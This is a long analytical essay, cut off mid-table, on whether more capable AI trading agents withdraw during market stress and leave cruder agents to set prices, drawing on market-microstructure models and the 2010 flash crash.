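# Whether capable AI agents withdraw under stress and leave crude agents to set the outcome

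## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

According to the withdrawal conjecture, when many AI agents of different ability act at the same time and conditions become uncertain, the more capable agents stop acting, and simpler or misaligned agents then determine the outcome. The idea comes mostly from financial markets, where automated traders offer to buy and sell in calm times and may withdraw their offers in a crash. It is unproven, and some of the best market records are evidence against it.

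Retail trading is a concrete example. Robinhood (2026), an American broker, reported in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts through which an AI agent can trade for them. These agents carry out nearly 30 million actions a day, according to 卜 in *睡着觉也能炒股？* (roughly, "Trading stocks in your sleep?"), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Customers who use the broker's newer built-in agents choose the model. GPT-6 Luna is free until the end of the year, while GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 are billed by use. A planned feature will let customers give the agent a strategy to repeat, overnight if needed.

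Now suppose that bad news arrives at night. The agents running on stronger models detect that prices no longer behave as they did last week and that their forecasts are unreliable, so they cancel their orders and wait. The agents with a standing instruction to sell after a 5% fall keep selling. If enough of the stronger agents have stopped trading, these sales set the price for everyone else. This hypothetical case includes every condition the conjecture requires.

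### How a market can lose its liquidity

Most exchanges run on an order book, a list of the offers that traders have posted and not yet cancelled. An offer to buy at a stated price is a bid, and an offer to sell is an ask. If the best bid for a share is 99.98 and the best ask is 100.02, a trader can sell at once for 99.98 or buy at once for 100.02. The four-cent gap is the spread. A market maker posts both a bid and an ask, and earns the spread when one trader sells to it and another buys from it.

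Liquidity is the ability to trade a given amount quickly without moving the price much, and it depends on how many shares traders are offering to buy or sell near the best price. Suppose the order book holds bids for 1,000 shares at 99.98 and another 1,000 at 99.90, and the next bid is at 97. Selling 2,000 shares lowers the price by eight cents, and selling one more lowers it by almost another three dollars. If a single market maker posted the two upper bids and cancels them, the first share sells at 97, even if nothing about the company has changed.

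Many market makers today are high-frequency traders (HFTs), automated traders that trade very often and hold small positions for short times. But not all HFTs are market makers. The term "high-frequency" refers to their speed, not to the service a market maker provides to other traders, and many HFTs mostly take other people's offers.

Most electronic market makers are free to leave. Exchanges require firms with a certain formal status to quote, but a firm can post bids and asks all day as a trading strategy without that status, and its software can cancel them in a fraction of a second. Even a formal duty may not help much. If it sets no limit on the price, a firm can satisfy it with a stub quote, a placeholder order at an absurd price such as one cent.

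Market makers stay in the market mainly because it is profitable. Aldridge (2026) models this in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*. The model contains herd-followers, who always trade in the direction of the last price move, and "riders", profit-seeking traders who get in ahead of the herd. Market makers take the other side of the herd's orders. For each unit they absorb, they earn a net spread φ and lose, on average, λhq, where λ is the price impact of a unit of orders, h is the size of the herd, and q is the probability that the price keeps moving in the same direction. They stay while φ is larger than λhq. More riders raise q, and with enough of them λhq exceeds φ and the market makers leave.

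With λ = 1, h = 0.3 and φ = 0.2, the flip comes when q passes two thirds. All the market makers then leave at once, because each departure makes the trend more persistent and so worsens business for the rest. The average run of falling prices lengthens from 3.00 to 3.37 periods. The market makers leave when rider capital reaches 0.51 and return only once it drops below 0.21.

### Four claims in one

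The conjecture bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for the whole:

- (a) Agents withdraw under stress.
- (b) Withdrawal rises with capability.
- (c) The agents that remain are crude or misaligned.
- (d) The agents that remain determine the outcome.

Stress, in claim (a), means a period when uncertainty, losses or one-sided demand rise far above normal. Withdrawal can mean that an agent stops acting, acts less, or acts only on much worse terms for others. A market maker who widens the spread from four cents to four dollars has withdrawn only in the third sense, but for a seller in a hurry the effect is almost the same as if the market maker had stopped trading. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) simulates market makers that leave one after another as volatility rises, spreads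 widen and the book thins out. Because the researchers built that departure into the simulation, it isn't evidence that real market makers behave that way.

Without claim (b), the conjecture would be just the old observation that liquidity dries up in a crash. Claim (b) is also the hardest to pin down, because an agent can be better than others at forecasting, detecting danger or acting quickly without being better at all three. A very fast trader may forecast nothing beyond the next second, while a slow model may spot trouble an hour ahead but be unable to cancel an order in time. If the fastest traders stayed in the market during some crash, that would be evidence against (b) for speed, but (b) could still hold for forecasting and for detecting danger.

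Aldridge's model shows how a market can look like a case of (b) without being one. The market makers leave, the herd-followers stay, and stress lasts longer. Yet the market makers are no cleverer than the herd-followers. They differ because they earn a spread on each trade, while the herd-followers pay a fee. Whether the herd-followers take part at all depends heavily on what other herd-followers are doing. In a version of the model without market makers, Aldridge let profit-seeking agents learn by trial, with equally able agents in both runs. When 15% of them followed the herd at the start, fewer than 1% ended up doing so, and when 40% did, 98% ended up doing so.

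Claim (c) covers two different sorts of agent. A crude agent follows a fixed rule and ignores information that should change its action. The standard example comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Equilibria and Convergence in Fire Sale Games* (2022) cites an official US inquiry for the view that one participant's "arguably simplistic" selling algorithm set it off. A misaligned agent pursues goals that conflict with those of its users or of the system, and it may be very capable. This creates a tension in the conjecture, because if capability makes agents leave, capable misaligned agents should leave too, unless their goals give them a reason to stay that other capable agents lack. The riders in Aldridge's model are hard to classify because they serve their owners well but make the market worse by staying.

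Claim (d) rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that eighty careful agents value something at 100, twenty crude ones value it at 70, and the price is the average of all the valuations, (80 × 100 + 20 × 70) / 100 = 94. If sixty of the careful agents leave, twenty of each remain and the price falls to 85, although no agent has changed its valuation and no news has arrived.

The average drops because a larger share of the careful agents left. If three quarters of each group had gone, leaving twenty careful agents and five crude ones, the average would still be 94. The market would be much thinner, but its price would be no less accurate than before. So claim (d) depends on (b), or on some other reason for careful agents to leave in greater proportion.

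For the crude agents to determine the outcome for more than a moment, something must also keep the careful agents out as the price falls. Traders influence a market price according to the size of their orders, so one well-funded buyer can outweigh a thousand small sellers. Anyone who still thinks the asset is worth 100 can now buy it at 85, so the careful agents' absence creates a reward for coming back, and that reward grows as the price falls. In the Bitcoin simulation, agents with a contrarian rule end the crash by buying once the price has fallen far enough. Careful agents might stay out because they doubt that 100 is still right, lack money, or are subject to a rule that forbids trading in such conditions. Aldridge's gap between the point of exit and the point of return could also keep them out.

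### Other explanations of the same breakdown

Someone who sees only the price fall from 94 to 85 can't tell whether sixty careful agents left. At least three other explanations fit the same sort of breakdown, and none involves capable agents choosing to leave first.

One is that agents stay but reach their risk limits. A market maker who has bought from a long line of sellers holds a large stock of an asset whose price is falling, and each further purchase adds to the possible loss. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) models this. The price in the model equals the asset's underlying value, plus a term for the current flow of orders, minus a term for the market maker's inventory. The weights on both terms depend, within fixed bounds, on how much inventory the market maker was already carrying, so the same sale moves the price further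 when that inventory is large. The market maker never leaves but does offer worse terms, which is a form of withdrawal compatible with claim (a). The cause, however, is the limit on inventory, which would constrain a brilliant forecaster as much as a mediocre one. In the averaging example, the sixty careful agents still estimate 100 but have no room left to buy.

The agents might also all act alike. If all hundred read the same headline and each lowers its valuation by nine, the average is again 85, even though none has withdrawn. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists many agents' reliance on the same few models as a risk factor. It also describes how an error can spread through market signals when many agents respond to a signal separately and each response changes what the next agent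 sees.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) shows how much can depend on timing. In its simulated market, language-model agents sell after a bad headline. When each of 200 agents sold in a single order, the market crashed in 87% to 93% of runs. When each split the same sale into two equal orders over one trading cycle, it crashed in 13% to 17%, and with four orders it never did. The intended sales were the same in each case, and only the bunching of orders changed. With 400 agents or more, however, every run crashed even when the agents split their sales into two or four orders. That looks like a problem of too many sellers doing the same thing, which would arise even if they were all equally capable.

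In the last rival account, less capable agents leave first, the reverse of claim (b). In an experiment described by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), AI investors decided whether to withdraw their money from an investment. Simple trial-and-error learners overreacted and withdrew early, especially when the situation was uncertain. Agents built on language models, which could read the rules and reason about them, mostly came closer to the theoretically recommended choice, though they often disagreed with one another about what to do.

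In the averaging example, the exit of crude agents would help. If fifteen of the twenty left, the price would rise from 94 to about 98. But when leaving means taking money out of something that others depend on, the exit itself does the damage, even if nobody stays behind to make bad decisions. The experiment is therefore evidence against (b) in one setting, which differs from a market maker cancelling quotes in ways that could matter.

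Separating these explanations requires records of who traded, the order in which they stopped and how much inventory they held. If capable agents leave first, they should stop trading after signs of danger but before their inventories fill up. If risk limits cause the exits, traders should stop as their inventories fill up, whatever their skill. If the problem is that agents act alike, there may be no exit.

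### Where the idea stands in the literature

Writers on AI risk often cite the 2010 crash, but usually to make a different point. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the most extensive survey of the subject, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use it as their case study of "destabilising dynamics", in which agents that adapt to one another can set off runaway feedback. They stress the volume of trading, which rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, while the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. On their reading of later studies, high-frequency algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The danger they describe comes from fast agents that are actively trading, whereas the withdrawal conjecture concerns the danger when capable agents leave.

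Hammond and colleagues also worry that a handful of frontier models might end up making the decisions for a vast number of agents that only seem diverse. This is hard to reconcile with claim (b), which needs agents of clearly different ability in the same system. If nearly everyone's agent runs on the same two or three models, differences in ability will do little to determine which agents withdraw first.

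Other work treats the crash in much the same way. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) mentions it as an example of a destabilising feedback loop. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) presents it as a warning about agents that trade faster than people can react, and adds that more capable AI assistants tend to negotiate better deals for their users. On that view, a more capable agent has a reason to stay in the market, because it expects to win. An older simulation, *Rock around the Clock* (2014), also points away from the conjecture. Its slow traders trade at a constant pace, its fast traders are triggered by price movements, and flash crashes appear only when the fast traders are present. The model assumes this link between price movements and fast trading, so the link is no stronger as evidence than the assumed departures in the Bitcoin simulation. The model does show that a simulation can also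 produce crashes by assuming that fast traders enter rather than leave.

Nobody seems to have published the version in which more capable agents are more likely to withdraw, although a limited search could easily miss one. The closest is a fictional scenario in Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), in which AI agents at cloud companies mistake a flood of requests for a cyberattack and lock out new customers, which spreads the failure further. Large financial institutions have procedures that keep them out of the turmoil, while millions of retail investors have AI agents set up to act. This is close to claims (a) and (c), but the institutions stay out because they prepared for trouble, and the story doesn't depend on their having better AI.

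Reid and colleagues' advice to organisations points the same way. They recommend that an organisation whose agents deal with strangers on the open internet decide in advance when those agents must break off contact, for instance when a counterparty behaves oddly. They also observe that, among agents drawing on a shared resource, those instructed to hold back soon lose out to those that are not. Together, these points suggest that the sorting could happen regardless of how capable the agents are. If only careful organisations set such exit rules, a disturbance will remove their agents and leave the rest.

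## Why might a more capable agent be the first to leave?

A market maker offers its prices to anyone, and some of the customers who accept them know more than it does. They buy when the asset is about to rise and sell when it is about to fall, so the market maker loses on both trades. Economists call this kind of loss to better-informed customers adverse selection, and the orders that cause it are called toxic order flow. A market maker that spots toxic flow early has a reason to stop trading early, which is the main theoretical argument for claim (b), that withdrawal rises with capability. The argument holds for only some kinds of capability.

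### What it costs to trade with people who know more

Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* that adverse selection alone is enough to create a spread. Their market maker has no running costs, is indifferent to risk and, because of competition, makes no profit on average, yet it still sets its ask above its bid. The ask is its estimate of what the asset would be worth if the next customer turned out to be a buyer. Since some buyers have good news, a wish to buy is mildly good news and raises the estimate. A wish to sell lowers it. The market maker loses to informed customers and recovers the money from people who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash.

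Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, set out a version with explicit arrival rates. In each trading period there is a probability α that an information event occurs, meaning that some traders learn whether the asset will end the period at a high value or a low one. When this happens, their orders arrive at an average rate of μ per period, all on the same side. Uninformed buyers arrive at a rate of ε whether or not there is news, and so do uninformed sellers. Averaged over many periods, then, there are αμ informed orders and 2ε uninformed ones. PIN, the probability that an order comes from an informed trader, is

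PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

and if good and bad news are equally likely, the spread at the start of the period is

opening spread = PIN × (high value − low value).

Suppose α = 0.4, μ = 50 and ε = 40, and the asset will be worth $100.50 after good news and $99.50 after bad. PIN is 20/100 = 0.2 and the gap in value is $1, so the spread is $0.20, with a bid of $99.90 and an ask of $100.10. The market maker breaks even at these prices. It gains ten cents on each of the 80 uninformed orders, or $8 in total. It loses 40 cents on each of the 20 informed orders, also $8, because an informed buyer pays $100.10 for something worth $100.50.

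The market maker revises its prices after every order. If the first customer sells, the probability of bad news rises from 20% to 36%, and the bid and ask fall to about 99.78 and 100.00.

If μ rises from 50 to 200, PIN becomes 80/160 = 0.5 and the break-even spread widens to $0.50. A market maker that knows this can quote 99.75 and 100.25 and keep trading. So adverse selection alone isn't a reason to leave, as long as uninformed customers cover the losses.

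When ε = 0, there are no uninformed traders. PIN is then 1, the bid falls to 99.50 and the ask rises to 100.50. An informed buyer gains nothing by paying 100.50 for an asset worth exactly that, so informed traders stop trading too and the market shuts.

That case is extreme because the formula assumes that uninformed customers keep coming however wide the spread gets. Glosten and Milgrom allow them to turn away, and then a market can shut much sooner. Suppose half of the uninformed customers decide to wait when the spread is 50 cents. ε falls to 20, PIN rises to 80/120, and the spread has to be 67 cents. If that drives ε down to 5, the spread has to be 89 cents. When each widening drives away enough of the remaining customers, the market maker can't break even at any spread, although many people would have traded at the old spread.

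A closed market also tends to stay closed. As Glosten and Milgrom point out, the market maker learns what the insiders know through trades. Without trades, it learns nothing and may have to set even worse prices next. The market reopens only when the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way.

The same learning helps the market maker while trade continues. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) argues that the simple rule that more informed traders widen the spread needs modifying once the spread can change over time. One reason is already present in the 1985 model, where the market maker's and insiders' estimates tend to converge as they trade. A market maker that can survive the first losses may therefore face less danger later.

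### Two market makers, one of which notices

The analysis so far assumes that the market maker knows α, μ and ε. The case for claim (b) starts from a market where some market makers know them and others don't.

Suppose μ has risen to 200 but two market makers still quote 99.90 and 100.10, a half-spread of $0.10. In an average period they face 80 uninformed orders and 80 informed ones. The uninformed orders bring in $8 and the informed orders cost $32. If the two market makers split the gains and losses equally, each loses $12.

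Now the capable agent detects the change, stops trading and loses nothing. The crude agent follows its fixed rule and keeps the old prices, so it receives all 160 orders and loses $24.

The capable market maker can do better still if it can tell which individual orders are informed. It declines those, keeps its 40 uninformed orders and earns $4. The crude market maker then gets the other 40 uninformed orders and all 80 informed ones, and loses $28. This is worse for it than if its rival had left, because the rival is still taking half of the uninformed orders.

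The example supports claims (b) and (c) together, since the agent that sees the danger gains by avoiding the toxic flow, which then goes to the agent that doesn't see it. But in the most damaging version, the capable agent never leaves the market, so someone would have to check which orders it took, not just whether it was active, to detect the avoidance.

This kind of selection can happen without a crisis. Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, review research on American stockbroking in which firms keep the retail orders they can easily identify as uninformed and route the rest onward. The venue of last resort then faces a more informed mix of customers. They describe this arrangement as stable, so a crude market maker may face this selection even on an ordinary day.

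An automated market maker on a blockchain is close to a pure crude market maker. It is a pool of two currencies that computes its price by formula from what it holds. The price changes only when someone trades with the pool, and an open pool has to fill every order that satisfies the formula. On the network that Adadurov and colleagues study, a pool's price can stay out of date for about twelve seconds while the market price moves elsewhere. They compared four such pools with the exchange Binance from June to August 2026. In trending markets, customers who traded with the trend paid an effective spread 0.111 percentage points lower than customers who traded against it. This means the pools sold too cheaply when the price was rising and paid too much when it was falling.

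A crude market maker with $240 of capital that loses $24 a period can do this for only ten periods. The conjecture therefore requires either a short crisis or crude agents with a lot of capital. Claim (d), that the agents that remain determine the outcome, holds only until that capital runs out.

### Buying speed and foresight separately

*High-Frequency Trading and Market Stability* (Bongaerts and Van Achter, 2015) contains the closest formal model of the conjecture. The model is useful here because it separates two kinds of capability, speed and foresight. Everyone can be an ordinary, slow market maker, but before trading begins, each can instead pay for better technology. The model covers the cases where that technology offers speed, foresight or both. A fast trader checks the market more often and so can undercut other people's prices sooner. A smart trader gets an imperfect signal of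 whether the next customer is informed.

Speed on its own does no harm in the model. Nobody buys it if it is too expensive for what it delivers. If it is cheap enough, fast traders take over the whole market and their competition narrows the spread more quickly.

Foresight alone produces the sorting seen in the two-maker example. Smart traders hold back when their signal warns of an informed customer, whose order then goes to a slow trader. The slow traders lose more than their share, and some of them quit. If they all quit, a warning would freeze the market, because nobody would be left to make an offer. In this version, people stop buying foresight before the last slow traders have gone, because Bongaerts and Van Achter assume that a freeze costs a smart trader at least as much as the trader's information is worth. With a smaller cost, the conclusion could be different.

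Problems arise when one technology gives traders both speed and signals of informed trading, and the speed is cheap. The savings from speed can then offset losses from the occasional freeze, so more traders adopt the technology and crowd out the slow ones. In quiet conditions the market works better, with lower costs and prices that adjust faster. When the signals point to informed trading, the advanced traders stay away and hardly anyone else is left. They may withdraw even when the suspicion is wrong, because a typing error that sets off a run of market orders can look just like trading by a customer with inside knowledge.

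This supports claim (b) where capability means foresight, and speed makes the consequences worse. Claim (c) has less support. The slow traders understand that they get the worse orders and respond by taking part less, so they aren't crude in the sense of ignoring what they should know. If enough of them have gone, trading stops under stress, and no group of simple agents takes over and sets a bad price.

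*Competition among Liquidity Providers with Access to High-Frequency Technology* (Bongaerts and van Achter, 2020), a later version of the model, gives more weight to the benefits of foresight. A market may be so toxic that no ordinary market maker can afford to quote in it, and traders who can recognise informed orders may revive trading there. The slow traders still cut their participation, because a disproportionate share of the orders they win are ones that a better-informed rival didn't want. That can reduce liquidity and welfare even when the new technology is cheaper and gives its users better information. It also reverses the order of departure in the conjecture, because the less capable agents leave first, and they leave in normal times because the capable ones are there.

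### How everyone can stop at once

In the explanations so far, somebody knows more about the asset than the market maker does. *Market opacity and fragility* (Cespa and Vives, 2026) derives a collapse in liquidity from a model in which nobody has that advantage, but some traders cannot see other people's orders.

The model has two rounds of trading. A first group of investors arrives with a risk it wants to shed and sells part of it in each round. A second group arrives for the second round with a risk of its own. Dealers take the other side of these trades, but they dislike risk, so the more they have to hold, the worse the prices they offer.

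If the second group of investors can see that the first is still selling, it buys some of what is on offer, because the selling has pushed the price down for no lasting reason. These investors aren't market makers, but their buying supplies liquidity and leaves less for the dealers to absorb. If they can't see the first group's orders, they don't know whether to buy or sell in response. They trade only to reduce their own risk, perhaps selling at the same time as the first group, and the dealers have to absorb everything.

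Poor visibility also creates a feedback loop. Each group runs the risk that the other's unseen orders will move the price. If the second group's orders start to move it more, trading becomes riskier for the first group, which trades less. Dealers then carry less of the first group's risk, so its orders move the price less. This makes the price more predictable for the second group, which trades more, and its orders move the price even more. As a result, the group that pays the most for liquidity also uses the most, although people normally buy less liquidity when it gets more expensive.

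If the loop is strong enough, the market has three possible equilibria, two of them stable. When traders see nothing of earlier orders and every dealer is present in both rounds, the condition is

τᵤτᵥ < γ / (4(γ + γₕ)³)

where τᵤ measures how predictable the investors' trading needs are, τᵥ how predictable the asset's final value is, and γ and γₕ how much risk dealers and investors will tolerate. With γ = 1 and γₕ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.188. If τᵥ = 0.1 and τᵤ = 2, the left-hand side is 0.2 and there is only one equilibrium. If uncertainty rises so that τᵤ falls to 1, the left-hand side is 0.1 and there are three. In Cespa and Vives's simulation of this shock, the market moves to a worse equilibrium in which illiquidity is 44% higher and price volatility 70% higher. It recovers when τᵤ goes back to 2.

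The dealers keep trading throughout this simulated crash, but on worse terms. The second group can't supply liquidity because it sees too little of the order flow, so a clearer view would have brought in more liquidity, the reverse of claim (b). But investors who can see the flow also shed more of their own risk. In the most crisis-like settings Cespa and Vives tried, illiquidity was slightly higher in the fully transparent market (4.8) than in the two stable outcomes of the opaque one (4.2).

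Their model gives more support to the idea that a small withdrawal can have large effects. In another simulation, where traders see earlier orders only unclearly, cutting the share of dealers present in both rounds from 90% to 80% raises illiquidity by 80%. The dealers who leave do so for an outside reason, such as a cyberattack, and are no more capable than those who stay.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) models financial institutions, some managed by AI and some by people, that each decide whether to run or stay after a shock. Running means selling assets or withdrawing funding, and it pays zero. Staying costs c, for instance the cost of financing a position, and brings in b if there is no crisis. An institution that stays therefore earns b − c if there is no crisis and −c if there is one. A crisis happens if the share of institutions that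 run reaches θ, the resilience of the system.

Each institution has its own imprecise reading of the system's resilience, θ, and runs if the reading is low enough. An institution on the borderline between running and staying thinks any share of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to run. The probability that this share stays below θ is then θ, so staying is worth bθ − c on average, which is zero when θ = c/b. This is the threshold below which a system has a crisis. With b = 2 and c = 1, it is 0.5.

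AI changes this in three ways. First, it can make the readings more precise. This doesn't move the threshold, but it changes how many institutions run. Suppose the readings err by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error equally likely. At a resilience of 0.55 the system is safe, yet a quarter of the institutions run. At 0.45 it is unsafe, and three quarters run. If the errors shrink to 0.01, nobody runs in the first case and everybody runs in the second. Better detection of danger therefore reduces withdrawals when the system is safe and increases them when it is not.

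AI systems may also rely on much the same data. If this shared data is precise enough relative to each system's private information, the same level of resilience can lead to several outcomes, and institutions can withdraw simply because each expects the others to.

The third effect comes from speed. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that a person who tries to run succeeds with probability p, while an AI always succeeds. If m is the share of institutions run by AI, the threshold becomes

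θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − m)p + m].

With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the resilience a system needs to survive is 0.30 when no institutions use AI, 0.40 when half do and 0.50 when all do. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would therefore survive only if no institutions used AI. A failed attempt to leave takes nothing out of the system, so the same amount of fear does more damage when more attempts succeed.

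Danielsson and Uthemann argue in their text that the first to run get better prices, which rewards acting early. But their equations contain only one moment of choice, so they can't show capable agents leaving before others. They do show who gets stuck. If everyone tries to run in the half-AI market, all of the AI-run half gets out, along with 60% of the rest. The remaining fifth of the market is made up entirely of people who were too slow. That resembles claim (c), but these people wanted to leave and would have been right to. It also fits claim (d) poorly, because those who leave cause the crisis that those left behind suffer.

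### Why a better forecaster might stay

A capable agent that detects toxic flow can widen its spread rather than stop quoting. In the two-maker example, it could quote 99.75 and 100.25, which breaks even when μ is 200. At first this would look much like leaving, because as long as the crude market maker still offers 99.90 and 100.10, every customer goes there and the capable one does no business. Under the definition used so far, this is withdrawal in the third sense, acting only on much worse terms for others.

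Once the crude market maker runs out of money, the capable agent has no competitors and can charge more than the break-even price. At a half-spread of $0.35, the 80 uninformed orders bring in $28 and the 80 informed ones cost $12, for a profit of $16 a period. Even if half of the uninformed customers refuse to pay that much, it still makes $2. So the more rivals leave, the more a capable agent stands to gain by being in the market.

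Glosten and Milgrom noticed that the market in their model shuts partly because competition forces the market maker to break even on every trade. A market maker with some monopoly power could accept losses on some trades, learn from them, and earn the money back later. The exit of rivals can provide that power. Customers then pay far more than before, but an agent that understands the situation sets the price.

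An agent that can screen individual orders can also stay, and it can offer its customers better terms. If the capable market maker is alone and can recognise three quarters of the 80 informed orders, it has to serve only the other 20. This restores the mix of orders it faced before the trouble began, so it breaks even at the old half-spread of $0.10.

Adadurov and colleagues calculate how much of this screening a slow market maker would need to offset its slowness. In their 2026 data for the cryptocurrency ether, the average price movement over one second was 84.5% smaller than over twelve seconds. A market maker that can't change its price for twelve seconds therefore has to turn away at least 84.5% of informed orders to match the spread of one that reprices every second and turns away none. If price changes had followed a normal bell curve, the minimum would have been 71.1%. The actual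 minimum is higher because the price usually didn't move from one second to the next, and fast repricing is worth more when long still periods alternate with sudden jumps. The calculation assumes that screening is free and never rejects an uninformed customer, so a real slow market maker would presumably need to turn away an even larger share of informed orders.

Repricing and screening both work only if the forecast is still good. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that it would be in a serious crisis. They argue that AI learns from past data and every financial crisis differs in its details from earlier ones, so an AI system's decisions are least reliable when they matter most. They also allow that sophisticated AI might support liquidity through better hedging. But if they are right about crises, the best forecaster in calm times may not be the best in a crash, and its calm-time record is a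 weak guide to whether it will stay. Easley and colleagues, who are more hopeful, suggest that market makers with a live measure of toxicity could control their risk and perhaps remain active when prices are volatile, though this depends on whether such a measure works.

### Which capability points which way

An agent is most likely to leave when it can detect danger but can't measure it. Suppose a market maker knows informed orders have increased, but knows only that μ is between 50 and 5,000. With the other numbers as before, the break-even spread could be anything from $0.20 to $0.96. The only safe quote is so wide that making it is little different from leaving. An agent that didn't detect the increase would keep quoting, and one that knew μ was 200 would quote a spread of $0.50. The agent in between has good reason to leave, so withdrawal might rise with capability up to a point and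 then fall.

An agent that forecasts well usually has reason to stay, either by changing its price or by choosing its customers, unless it forecasts that the market is about to fail. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, an agent that correctly judges resilience to be low has reason to run, and it can't reprice instead.

Speed could make an agent leave either later or earlier. A market maker that can cancel its offers in a thousandth of a second can afford to wait until trouble arrives, whereas a slow one has to leave at the first hint of it. On that reasoning, the fastest agents should be among the last to go. But if everyone decides to leave at the same moment, the fastest will be gone first, and the slow ones will trade at prices they were trying to cancel. Speed by itself therefore affects who manages to leave more than who wants to. In Bongaerts and Van Achter's model, speed combined with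 foresight can sustain a market in which almost everyone withdraws on the same signal.

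## Who left and who stayed in the flash crash of 6 May 2010?

That afternoon, the market for E-mini futures (contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares) and the market for the shares themselves broke down a few minutes apart. The fastest traders in futures carried on much as before, while many automated firms stopped trading shares. The conjecture therefore has to be judged separately for each market.

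### From 2:32 to 3:08

Share prices had been falling since the morning on news of the European debt crisis. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators, describes the early decline as significant but not extraordinary. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed.

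The fund manager used a program to do the selling. According to the regulators' final findings, released on 30 September 2010 and collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. Higher volume made it sell faster, even if other traders were only passing the same contracts back and forth.

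This selling program was a crude agent in the strict sense, since it followed a fixed rule and ignored the price. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, so it didn't simply take every bid.

At first, the buyers included HFTs, long-term investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought futures while selling shares or funds that track the index, which supported the futures price but spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

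At 2:45:28, bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. The exchange, CME, then paused trading for five seconds. Its software does this automatically when a chain of stop-loss orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level) would otherwise move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day. The price then steadied, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

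Euromoney's *FX news* quoted CME's chief executive as saying that the pause gave the market a chance to find liquidity at a crucial time. CME designed the mechanism, so its chief executive isn't a neutral judge, and one case can't rule out that the price would have turned anyway. Still, the fall had lasted thirteen minutes and ended within seconds of the pause.

The worst share trades came around and after this point, when futures were already recovering. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and some shares sold for a cent.

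### Sixteen very fast accounts

The best evidence on who left the futures market comes from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), which used confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. Each record included the buyer's and seller's accounts, the time to the nearest second, and which side had accepted the other's offer. More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days. No account had a formal duty to make a market, so the researchers had to infer each one's role from its behaviour.

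The researchers looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. An account had to have traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its position at the close could average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its position during the day had to stay within a tighter band around that closing level. About 200 accounts passed. The researchers labelled the 16 with the most trades High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. The average High Frequency Trader traded about 30 times as often as the average Market Maker.

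Each account's label was based on its behaviour from 3 to 5 May and stayed fixed on 6 May. If the labels had been based on behaviour on 6 May, any HFT that stopped acting like one would have dropped out of the group, and the group would have appeared to stay in the market even if some of its members had left.

All 16 HFTs traded at some point on 6 May. As a group they traded roughly 77% more contracts than their daily average over the previous three days, and the Market Makers traded roughly 82% more. Total volume grew faster, from 2.4 million contracts to 5.1 million, so the HFTs' share fell from 34.22% to 28.57% and the Market Makers' from 10.49% to 9.00%. These figures cover the whole day, and the fall took up only thirteen minutes of it.

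To see what happened inside those minutes, Kirilenko and colleagues related each group's inventory to the price, second by second:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢ(Δpₜ₋ᵢ / 0.25) + εₜ, with i running from 0 to 20.

Here yₜ is the number of contracts the group holds at second t, and Δyₜ is the number it bought, net of sales, in that second. Δp is the change in price, and dividing it by 0.25 converts it into ticks, the smallest price steps allowed. β₀ is the number of contracts the group buys in the same second as a one-tick rise, β₁ is the number it buys one second later, and so on up to twenty seconds. The φ and δ terms allow for the group's tendency to reverse recent trades and return to a small inventory. α is a constant, and εₜ is the unexplained remainder.

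The researchers then let every coefficient take a different value while the price was falling (2:32:00 to 2:45:28) and while it was recovering (2:45:33 to 3:08:00). If a group's pattern didn't change in the crash, the differences from its usual coefficients should be close to zero. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) has since applied the same method to 148 other sudden price moves.

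Their estimates imply the following responses to a one-tick fall, where plus means the group bought contracts and minus means it sold them.

| Group and timing | Ordinary trading | During the fall | During the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFTs, same second | −31.5 | −32.8 | +9.4 |
| HFTs, one second later | −15.0 | −11.9 | −5.4 |
| Market Makers, same second | +15.5 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Market Makers, one second later | +0.5 | −10.9 | −5.1 |

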